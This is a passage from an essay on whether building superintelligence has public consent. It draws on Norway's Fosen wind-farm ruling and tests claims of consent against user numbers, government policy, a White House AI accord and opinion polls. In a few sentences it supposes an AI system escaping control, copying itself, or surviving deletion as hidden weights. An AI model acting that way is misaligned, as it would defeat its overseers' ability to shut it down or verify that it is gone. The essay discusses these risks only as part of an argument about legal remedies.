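The condition about future generations would be the hardest to satisfy. A mine that damages one valley may still leave a people's descendants most of their land, but extinction would leave no descendants. Read strictly, this condition would rule out overriding a refusal for any system with a serious chance of killing everyone. A government could reply that future generations would suffer just as much if a rival's system escaped control. That reply is worth considering, but it supports only what the emergency requires. It might justify building defences, or even disabling the rival's computers, well before it justified building another superintelligence.

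Even this test would protect only people who could bring a case. An American court might hear a case from American voters whose government ignored their refusal, but Kenyans whose parliament had voted no would have no obvious court to turn to. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and its advisory opinions aren't binding.

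## Repairing a project built without valid consent: Norway's Fosen wind farms

A government may override people's objections and lose in court only after the project is finished. This happened on Norway's Fosen peninsula, where 151 wind turbines stand on the winter pastures of Sami reindeer herders. In October 2021 Norway's Supreme Court ruled the turbines' licences invalid, but the turbines were still running five years later.

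### From licence to operation

South Sami herders have grazed reindeer in these mountains in winter since before the 1500s, according to *Rapport fra Norconsult om Fosenreinen forteller om mulige konsekvenser og interessekonflikt* (Vogt and Alnes, 2026). Two herding groups now share the peninsula, Sør-Fosen sijte in the south and Nord-Fosen siida in the north. Each has three family units, and together the groups may keep up to 2,100 reindeer.

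Norway's energy directorate licensed four wind farms on Fosen in June 2010, according to the Supreme Court of Norway in *HR-2021-1975-S* (2021), including Storheia, on the southern group's land, and Roan, on the northern group's. Both groups appealed. In August 2013 the energy ministry upheld the licences but cut part of the Roan site. It accepted that Roan would have "large negative" consequences for herding but thought herders could still use the area if they worked harder. It also thought Storheia would remain usable as winter pasture.

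In 2014 the developer, Fosen Vind, asked a court to decide how much compensation it owed. The herders used the case to challenge the licences themselves. The state let the company take over the land before the courts had finished, and construction began in June 2016. In 2017 a district court found that Storheia did not violate the southern group's rights.

The southern group also complained to the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, with help from the Saami Council. On 10 December 2018 the committee asked Norway to suspend construction at Storheia. Norway refused 11 days later, according to the Saami Council's *Confound by Norway's disrespect of CERD's request in the Fosen case*. Roan began operating in 2019, and the company completed Storheia in 2020.

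In June 2020 an appeal court found that the pastures at Storheia and in the eastern part of Roan had in practice been lost. It awarded each group about NOK 44.6 million, several times what the district court had granted, mostly to pay for fencing in part of the herd and feeding it through late winter. With some doubt, the appeal court concluded that this feeding would prevent a violation of the herders' rights. The southern group took the case to the Supreme Court.

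### Article 27 and the threshold of harm

The court decided the case under article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids states to deny members of minorities the right to enjoy their own culture together with the rest of their group. The covenant takes precedence over ordinary Norwegian law, so a licence that violates article 27 is void.

The state argued that article 27 protects only individuals and that the herding groups could not rely on it. The Supreme Court agreed that individuals hold the right, but ruled that the groups could bring the claim on their members' behalf because the members practise their culture together.

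The court held that a "substantive, negative impact" on people's ability to enjoy their culture is enough for the right to be "denied", even without a total ban on herding. It drew on decisions of the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant. The committee found no violation in a Finnish case where logging had caused Sami herders extra work and expense, but it did find one in a Peruvian case where thousands of animals had died and a herder had been forced off her land. The Fosen herders did not have to show damage as severe as in the Peruvian case. As in *Saramaka*, the court also had to consider the turbines together with other projects, past and planned.

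From January to around Easter the reindeer live on lichen, which they can reach most easily on high ridges where the wind clears the snow. The turbines stand along those ridges, and the appeal court had found that reindeer would avoid them. Storheia was the southern group's only secure pasture in years when ice covered the others. Fosen Vind's *The Fosen development and reindeer husbandry* gives figures that understate the loss, because they leave out the land the animals avoid and don't account for some land being more useful than the rest. According to the document, the company's three wind farms on the peninsula cover about 60 square kilometres of a 4,339 square kilometre grazing district, and roads and equipment directly affect up to 3 per cent of those 60.

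The herders could not easily absorb the loss. Leif Arne Jåma, who leads the southern group, made just under NOK 300,000 in profit in 2018. If the herd shrank sharply, one of the three families might give up herding, and the other two would struggle to gather and slaughter the animals on their own. The Supreme Court accepted that the wind farms threatened the existence of herding on Fosen. It gave extra weight to the vulnerability of South Sami culture and language, which depend heavily on herding.

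### Why green energy did not outweigh the harm

Fosen Vind argued that the court should weigh the herders' rights against society's need for renewable energy. The court agreed that the need was crucial but refused to weigh it against those rights. Other articles of the covenant, such as those on free expression and movement, expressly allow states to limit those rights for certain purposes. Article 27 has no such clause, although a state may suspend it in a public emergency. The court reasoned that a minority would have little protection if the majority could restrict its rights whenever the majority had a legitimate need.

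This is stricter than Canada's *Tsilhqot'in* test, under which a government can justify an intrusion with a compelling enough objective. The Norwegian court would require balancing only if article 27 conflicted with another basic right, possibly the right to a healthy environment. It found no such conflict at Fosen because the state could have chosen sites that did less harm to herding. The directorate had considered several projects in the region in 2009, and a key factor in its choice was how far the planning for each had advanced.

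The court also rejected winter feeding, the remedy the appeal court had in effect used to save the licence. Nobody in Norway had tried keeping half a herd in a fenced area for about 90 days each winter, and nobody had properly studied whether this was compatible with Sami herding.

### The part that consultation played

The authorities had consulted closely with the herders and changed some of the plans in response. The Supreme Court counted this in the state's favour, but held that serious enough harm violates the covenant even if the state has consulted the minority. It also held that the covenant does not strictly require that the minority's participation contribute to the decision.

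The court therefore found a violation of cultural rights without applying an FPIC rule or relying on the herders' lack of consent. If the turbines had done less damage, the licences might have survived despite the herders' objections. Fosen is better evidence of what happens after a project is found unlawful than of the strength of a right to refuse.

### Invalid licences and working turbines

All 11 judges agreed on the result, but they did not order anyone to remove the turbines. The case had begun as a dispute over compensation, so the court formally ruled the compensation proceedings for the two wind farms inadmissible. The herders' lawyers said the turbines could be torn down, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* (2021). Chief Justice Toril Marie Øie later told a newspaper that removal was outside the case because the herders had not asked for it. Aneo,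 which operates Roan, quotes her in *Facts on the two Fosen wind farms and the Supreme court ruling*.

By December 2021 the ministry planned to amend the licences and look for ways to reduce the harm, according to a letter from the Sami Parliament (Sametinget), *Vedrørende Olje- og energidepartementets forhåndsvarsel om saksbehandling etter Høyesteretts dom* (2021). EnergyWatch's *Reindeer herding and wind power must coexist, says Norwegian minister* reported a Sami objection that the government did not seem to be considering removing the wind farms.

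The government had reasons for this. The energy minister, Terje Aasland, said the court had not specified what should happen to the turbines, and that the licences had failed because they lacked adequate measures to protect herding. He wanted a new assessment so that the next decision would hold up. According to Aneo, the turbines also produce about 1.9 terawatt hours a year, which is enough for about 100,000 households and makes up a fifth of Norway's wind power.

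Aneo argued that the state had violated the herders' rights by granting a flawed licence, and that the builders had not violated anyone's rights. It considered its licence valid until the ministry made a new decision. It also said that by 2016 the northern herders had signed a statement that they disputed only the amount of compensation, not the licence's validity. The judgment does not mention this statement. If Aneo's account is right, it had some reason to think it could build at Roan, but the herders signed about three years after the ministry had rejected their appeal.

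The ministry and Aneo both relied on the finding that herding was under threat in the long run, which they took to mean there was time to find a solution. The Norwegian National Human Rights Institution (NIM), a public body that monitors human rights, disagreed. Its *About the wind farms on Fosen and the Supreme Court judgment* treats the violation as already under way, which meant the state had to end it as soon as possible. NIM accepted that governments have considerable freedom in how they repair a violation. The ruling the herders had won set no deadline, and the wind farms kept operating during the studies.

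### The protests and the settlements

In late February 2023, about 500 days after the judgment, young Sami activists occupied the energy ministry's reception area and then blocked the entrances to other ministries. Greta Thunberg joined them. On 2 March Aasland apologised to the herders for the violation (Ministry of Energy, *Norwegian Government apologises to Sámi reindeer herders on the Fosen peninsula*, 2023). The turbines kept running and the protests continued. Norwegian authorities later charged 20 activists and supporters with blocking government buildings, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

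The government started mediation that April, led by a national mediator, a judge and a reindeer herder. The southern group settled in December 2023. Grist's *Norway to pay Sámi reindeer herders millions for violating their human rights* (2023) reported that the northern group was still demanding demolition. That group settled the following March.

The terms are nearly the same for both groups:

- *Consent.* The herders agree that the turbines may run until the current licences expire, which at Roan is in 2043.
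- *Money.* Each company pays its group NOK 7 million a year.
- *Land.* The state looks for extra winter pasture outside Fosen, with the aim of having it ready for the winter of 2026/27.
- *Veto.* The companies can't apply to renew a licence without the herders' consent.

The Ministry of Energy's *Agreement between Nord-Fosen siida and Roan Vind* (2024) adds a proposed NOK 5 million grant for a South Sami cultural fund.

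Jåma welcomed the southern deal, saying in the Ministry of Energy's *Agreement between Sør-Fosen Sijte and Fosen Vind* (2023) that it secured herding "for generations" and that politicians now had to make sure nothing similar happened again. In a letter, Olje- og energidepartementet's *Avtale mellom Sør-Fosen sijte og Fosen Vind DA* (2023), the minister accepted that the state must repair a violation but wrote that an agreement between private parties could do so, with the minority's consent weighing heavily. Since the southern group had consented and believed that herding could continue, he concluded that there was no longer a violation and dropped the review of the Storheia licence. NIM's *Agreement Reached with Reindeer Owners in Fosen* also accepts that such agreements can repair violations. The law firm SVW (2024) was a little more sceptical and put "solution" in quotation marks.

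### How construction changed the remedy

In 2013 the ministry could have protected the pastures by refusing two licences, and the developers would have lost mainly their planning costs. By 2021, removing the turbines would have meant scrapping wind farms that, by Aneo's estimate, cost about NOK 5.7 billion to build. The herders could therefore realistically expect a weaker remedy than in 2013, even though their legal position was much stronger.

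Together the two companies pay NOK 14 million a year, about a quarter of one per cent of what the wind farms cost to build. That is roughly 0.7 øre (NOK 0.007) for each kilowatt hour the turbines produce. The state is responsible for finding the pasture. The companies also had legal costs and years of uncertainty, but another developer could still conclude from Fosen that building first had paid off.

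It is hard to say how free the herders' consent was. They had lawyers, an experienced mediator and a unanimous judgment in their favor, and they obtained a veto that no Norwegian court had given them. But refusing would have meant more years of dispute with a ministry that wanted to keep the turbines. Their agreement seems to be real consent to the settlement, but it can't count as prior consent to the wind farms, which had already been built.

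The settlement also moved part of the burden to people who had not been involved. The state's preferred pasture is in the Østerdalen area, far from Fosen. *Frykter Fosen-rein skal endre bygda for alltid* (Slåen and Gregersen, 2026) reports that Olav Bakken, a farmer there, called the plan a new injustice and said local landowners had had little say. In September 2026 the consultancy Norconsult found the area suitable for winter grazing but warned of major conflicts with landowners and neighbouring herders, and of harm to wild reindeer, according to Vogt and Alnes. The herders' consent to the turbines depends partly on land that the state may have trouble providing.

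NIM asked the energy ministry in December 2024 how it was evaluating the case and had received no answer by February 2025 (NIM, *Oppfølgning*, 2025). In an interview on the fifth anniversary of the judgment, Jåma compared the decades of uncertainty to walking with a nail in his foot (Dunfjeld-Mølnvik and Eira, *Fem år siden Fosen-dommen*, 2026). His 26-year-old niece expects to take over the family's herding.

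Teknisk Ukeblad's *Hålogaland lagmannsrett* reports that an appeal court has since ruled the licence for another Norwegian wind farm, Øyfjellet, invalid because the authorities had not investigated the effects well enough. The company's lawyer says the court found no human rights violation. Like Fosen, Øyfjellet has kept operating.

### What could be undone after an AI system was built

Suppose a court found that a company had built a superintelligence without the legally required consent. No one has tried to undo such a system, so what follows is only argument. It also assumes that people could still switch the system off.

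| What the company did | What a court could order | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Gave customers access | Withdraw access | Code and decisions that customers had already based on the system |
| Stored the model's weights | Delete every copy the company controls | Copies that others had downloaded or stolen |
| Discovered new training methods | Stop publishing them | Methods that others had read, and what the staff remember |
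| Used the system to build a successor | Delete the successor as well | Rival models trained on the system's answers |
| Let the system act on its own | Disconnect it | Damage already done, and any copies it had made of itself |

In some ways, an AI system would be easier to undo than a wind farm. Deleting a file costs almost nothing, and the company could use its computers for something else. But the deletion would be harder to verify than the removal of a turbine, because an inspector can't easily prove that no copy of the model survives on a hidden drive. Other companies might also be able to replace the system quickly, which would not have been a risk with the turbines at Fosen.

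Deletion has a drawback for the company as well, since a higher court might overturn the ruling after the model was gone. A court could instead order an independent custodian to keep an encrypted copy that no one is allowed to run. That would be fair to the company, but it might be reckless if the model were so dangerous that its theft would be catastrophic.

The pressure to keep the system would probably resemble the pressure to keep the turbines. The company would say that deletion would destroy something the public had already made sacrifices for. A government that had encouraged the project would have its own reasons to look for "mitigating measures".

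### A halt, a bond or compensation

A state-ordered halt to construction during the litigation would have helped the herders most. Fosen Vind would have had to wait more than five years, from June 2016 until the Supreme Court ruled, which is a serious burden for a company that won on the licences in both lower courts. But the halt would have kept both outcomes possible. Instead, by building, the company got most of what it wanted before anyone knew whether it was entitled to it.

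Of the three remedies, only a halt keeps a refusal of superintelligence meaningful. It would have to start before development reaches the point where people could lose control of the system. A law could make the halt less disruptive by giving the court a deadline of a few months and stopping only the disputed training or internal use. The court should require a plausible case before ordering a halt, because otherwise any opponent could stop any AI project by filing a lawsuit.

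A bond is money that a developer deposits before it starts and loses if a court later rules against it. Suppose a company would gain $10 billion by starting before the ruling, whatever the court decided, and thinks it has a one-in-four chance of losing. A $20 billion bond would cost it only $5 billion on average, so it would still go ahead. To deter it, the bond would have to exceed $40 billion, which is the gain from starting early divided by the chance of losing. If the gain is enormous, few companies could afford a large enough bond, and those that could might be the ones most willing to gamble.

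A smaller bond could still pay for withdrawing a system safely, for inspectors to search for copies, and for customers to switch to something else. At Fosen, a fund for dismantling the turbines would have removed one argument for leaving them up, though the loss of their electricity would have remained another.

Compensation was workable at Fosen because the harm fell on six identifiable family units, and money and other land could replace part of what they had lost. It might also work for people who lost their jobs to an AI system, but it can't repair extinction or the permanent loss of self-government. Where compensation does work, it has to be high enough that companies don't treat it as an ordinary cost of building without consent.

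The herders' veto over new licences is the part of the Fosen settlements most worth copying. After the judgment, the turbines could run until the ministry decided otherwise, so inaction favoured the companies. That will change when the licences expire, because the companies will need the herders' agreement to apply for new ones. A law on superintelligence could put the burden on the developer in the same way from the start. If a court found that the public had not validly consented, the system would have to stop by a fixed date unless the public then agreed to let it continue.

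## Testing the consent claimed for AI so far

People on both sides of the argument about advanced AI often talk as though the public had already decided. Supporters can cite the number of people who use AI, the elected governments that promote it, and agreements between governments and companies, while opponents cite polls. The four words of FPIC can be used to check each claim.

### People use the products

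OpenAI said in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 72 per cent of US adults had used a major AI tool by August 2026, up from 50 per cent in November 2024. Most of these people use chatbots by choice. They find them useful and come back, and some pay for them, despite years of public warnings about where the technology might lead. How people spend their own time and money can be better evidence of what they want than their answers to a poll.

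Philosophers call agreement through conduct "tacit consent". John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that anyone who enjoys the benefits of a country, even by travelling on its roads, tacitly agrees to obey its laws. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep doesn't accept the captain's authority by staying there, if he can leave only by jumping into the sea.

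Giving up ChatGPT is much easier than leaving a ship, so Hume's reply doesn't rule out that users have accepted the product. But cancelling a subscription wouldn't let anyone avoid living with superintelligence.

A. John Simmons explains when silence can count as consent in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). In his example, a chairman tells the board that he is moving a meeting, asks for objections and hears none. The silence counts as consent because the members know he is asking them, have a clear chance to object, and can do so easily without suffering for it. No AI developer has asked its users whether it should build superintelligence and given them a deadline for objecting.

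The Rutgers survey also gives reasons to doubt that use is always free or informed. Among employed adults, 44 per cent used AI for work and 31 per cent said their job required it. If everyone whose job requires AI does use it, about seven in ten of those who use it at work are required to. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and their average score was 48 per cent, roughly what guessing would produce. Daily users scored 49 per cent, although 82 per cent of them said they understood the basics. The survey's 5,154 respondents were a non-random online sample, so these figures are less certain than the sample size might suggest.

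Even daily users seem to have agreed to something quite narrow. Almost half of them said they were worried about AI. Fewer than one in ten of all respondents would let it make final decisions on hiring, loans, parole and similar matters without human supervision. A person who won't let AI decide on a loan has hardly accepted a system that could outperform every human at everything. Counting chatbot users as supporters of superintelligence would be a mistake like the one in Sarayaku, where patients signed the oil company's list to get medical treatment and the company would have counted their signatures as support for its work.

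Even if each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion accounts belonged to a different person, the account holders would make up about 15 per cent of the world's population, and the other 85 per cent would be just as exposed to a superintelligence.

### Elected governments permit and promote the work

Democracies normally consent through elected legislatures, and no country held a referendum on the telephone or the smartphone. Companies could build them because the law did not forbid it, and voters could have elected politicians to change the law. On this view, the public has consented to a general rule that inventors don't need permission, and AI developers rely on that rule like everyone else.

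Many governments actively promote AI rather than merely tolerate it. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI and support the technology's development. Donald Trump won the election and repealed the order. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes an American delegation promoting AI to other countries while rejecting global governance of it. According to MeriTalk, governments at the same summit issued a declaration stressing "industry-led voluntary measures". In September 2026, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026) promoted AI as a source of productivity and scientific progress.

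Governments, many of them elected, did make these decisions, but about AI in general rather than superintelligence. Since September 2026, US federal agencies have blurred the difference by using "Super Intelligence" for everything from a frontier model to the AI behind a government website. A voter who approves of the website has not approved of a system that outperforms all humans. Congress has not voted to allow such a system and, as far as is known, neither has any other national legislature.

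Voters can refuse something through an election only if a candidate offers that option. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults from September 2026. About four in ten trusted neither main party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on the issue. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Disapproval doesn't cancel an election result, but it is a reason not to read the result as approval of a particular technology.

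Most Americans also do not expect the government to manage the risks for them. In a Pew survey from February 2026, 67 per cent had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI, according to *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*.

A democracy can ask voters directly about a single technology. In November 1978, Austria held a referendum on whether to start up its first nuclear power station, already built at Zwentendorf. About 50.5 per cent voted no, the plant never ran, and parliament banned nuclear power the next month. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a second reason to vote no. Still, Austrians voted on the power station itself, so nobody had to infer their view from how much electricity they used.

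### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that companies should apply to their most advanced models:

- *Internal controls* monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release.
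- *An internal team* checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- *An outside auditor or evaluator* assesses the controls independently.
- *A committee of independent directors* receives the reports and oversees the whole arrangement.

A defender of the accord could say it gives the public much of what it has asked for. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the day after the signing, found that 86 per cent of Americans wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. An elected president got the heads of rival companies to accept outside audits in a single afternoon, while a law might have taken years. The accord also covers training, so it addresses some risks that arise before release.

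But the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as telling companies to press ahead and "police yourselves". Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The government has since given the companies until 31 December to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026).

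The accord is about how companies should check their models. It doesn't address whether they should build superintelligence, and the public had no part in writing it. A mining company and a government could make an excellent agreement about dam inspections even if the people downstream had never agreed to the dam. Audits would make it easier to seek informed consent later, if the auditors published what they found.

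### What company leaders have said about permission

Several leaders of AI companies have nearly conceded that they lack the public's permission. In 2016 Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board, though OpenAI has never held such an election. He explained the plan by saying that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him.

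OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) offered the public a narrower role. In it, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems". They also argued that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and might take a global surveillance regime. The public could help set the rules for the system, but the three men had largely decided for themselves whether anyone should build it. They may be right that stopping would be difficult, which would give the public a reason to agree, but it doesn't show that the public has agreed.

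Amodei was blunter in a November 2025 interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*. Asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he supports regulation, but he did not propose waiting for a vote.

Others speak of trust. At the signing of the accord, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "Safety is how trust is earned", according to Basu. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In January 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned at Davos that the industry would lose its "social permission" to use scarce energy if AI did not improve things like health and education. This is the same idea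 as the mining industry's "social license", which a company can seek after deciding what to build.

Investors get better treatment than the public in one respect. Basu reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus. Investors who read the warning could decline to buy the shares. People who don't buy shares would face the same risks, but there is no requirement to send them a prospectus.

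### Polls show opposition

The Future of Life Institute sponsored the best-known poll on superintelligence and released it with the Statement in October 2025. The research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that supporters expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks".

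The survey then asked how such AI should be developed:

| Answer | Share | Bryson Gillette's label |
|---|---|---|
| It should never be developed | 30% | Not bought in |
| "developed only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe" | 34% | Not bought in |
| Answers between these positions | 16% | Ambiguous |
| "developed through normal business processes" | About 11% | Bought in |
| "developed as quickly as possible" | 5% | Bought in |

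Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the split of the 64 per cent. The 11 per cent is the 16 per cent "bought in" minus the 5 per cent. These labels are the closest anyone connected with the Statement has come to defining "buy-in".

The sponsor's summary slightly overstates this opposition. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) puts support for "the status quo of fast, unregulated development" at 5 per cent. But companies already develop AI through normal business processes, so 16 per cent is arguably the fairer figure. In the press release, Hardin quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts people who were ambiguous, unsure or content with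 business as usual as opponents of a race.

Only 30 per cent refused outright. Another 34 per cent set a condition, and together with the ambiguous and the "bought in" they make up 66 per cent. A developer that could prove its system safe might therefore find a large majority willing to accept it, if people believed the proof.

Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of what AI can already do and found that those who scored highest were the most cautious, with 72 per cent "not bought in", compared with 49 per cent of the lowest scorers. This suggests that the caution in polls like this isn't simply fear of what people don't understand, as is often claimed. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development, as were people who work in AI, 52 per cent of whom supported it. But the most popular option among people who work in AI was heavily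 regulated development, so at least a few of them must have supported both.

Other pollsters have found similar worries without the same sponsor. Quinnipiac University found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports another Bryson Gillette survey, of 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026, in which 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

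Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by a think tank that favours AI regulation.

| Survey | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
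| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

A company could quote the first row as a rejection of a ban, and a campaigner could quote the second as a mandate for one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Most of this evidence is American. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a campaign group, and 60 per cent supported banning the development of smarter-than-human AI. Pew's survey of 25 countries in spring 2025 had no campaign sponsor but asked only about AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited. This level of concern falls short of a worldwide refusal.

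A poll answer takes a few seconds, and the person giving it doesn't have to hear anyone else's reasons or live by the result. The village councils at Niyamgiri debated a mine for more than a month before they rejected it. Some opinions about AI also seem loosely held, since the share of people who are undecided varies between polls. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 27 per cent said the speed was about right, which left few people undecided. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports a similar share, 63 per cent, who said AI was advancing too quickly, but 16 per cent were not sure.

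The polls are only weak evidence of a deliberated refusal. But under FPIC the public doesn't have to refuse, because only an explicit yes counts as consent, and the polls are fairly good evidence against the claim that the public has already given one.

### The four claims against the four words

The marks below are judgements, and some of the "partly" marks are generous. The last row tests the claim that the public has refused.

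| Claim | Free | Prior | Informed | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use the products | Partly: most choose to, but 31% of US workers say their job requires it | No: people use models that companies have already built | No: daily users got 49% on a test of basic facts | No: users accepted a product, and nobody asked them about superintelligence |
| Elected governments permit it | Partly: many voters are free, but some governments are not freely elected | Partly: legislatures can still act before superintelligence exists | No: developers disclose little about unreleased systems | No: no national legislature is known to have approved it |
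| The White House accord | Partly: an elected president signed it, but the public had no part in the talks | Partly: it covers future training, but the companies had long since committed themselves | Partly: the text is public, but the audit reports go to company boards | No: it covers how to check models, not whether to build them |
| Polls show refusal | Yes: nobody pressed respondents for an answer | Partly: superintelligence doesn't exist yet, but the work is under way | Partly: the 2025 poll gave a description and both sides' arguments | No collective decision: individuals answered separately, and many set conditions |

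### Where ordinary democracy would also fail

Most laws would do badly in this table too. Party leaders put pressure on legislators, and donors pay for their campaigns, so their votes are not entirely free. Few legislators read every page of a long bill. Laws on technology usually come after the technology. Laws also bind people who voted against the government that passed them. In 2024 Britain's Labour Party won 63 per cent of the seats in the House of Commons with 34 per cent of the vote, but few people would call its tax laws void. The test may be too strict, since ordinary laws such as income tax also fail it.

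FPIC is too demanding a standard for income tax, but it was never meant for every law. The sliding scale reserves it for the gravest decisions. Ordinary laws can also rest on thin consent because voters can reverse them. A government that misjudges a tax can lose the next election, and its successor can repeal the tax. Decisions that can't be undone lack that safeguard, so the initial agreement to them has to be sounder.

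It is also possible to meet the standard. The councils at Niyamgiri came close when they refused a mine, and so did the communities at Upper Trishuli in Nepal when they accepted a dam.

Ordinary democracy does much better than any of the claims about AI in the "Consent" column. A council that approves a bypass may be badly informed and under pressure from a builder, but its members vote on it and the minutes record the result. None of the claims for AI includes such a decision by anyone with authority to speak for the public, although democracies already require one for a road.

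A vote in Congress would supply that decision for Americans, though not for people abroad.
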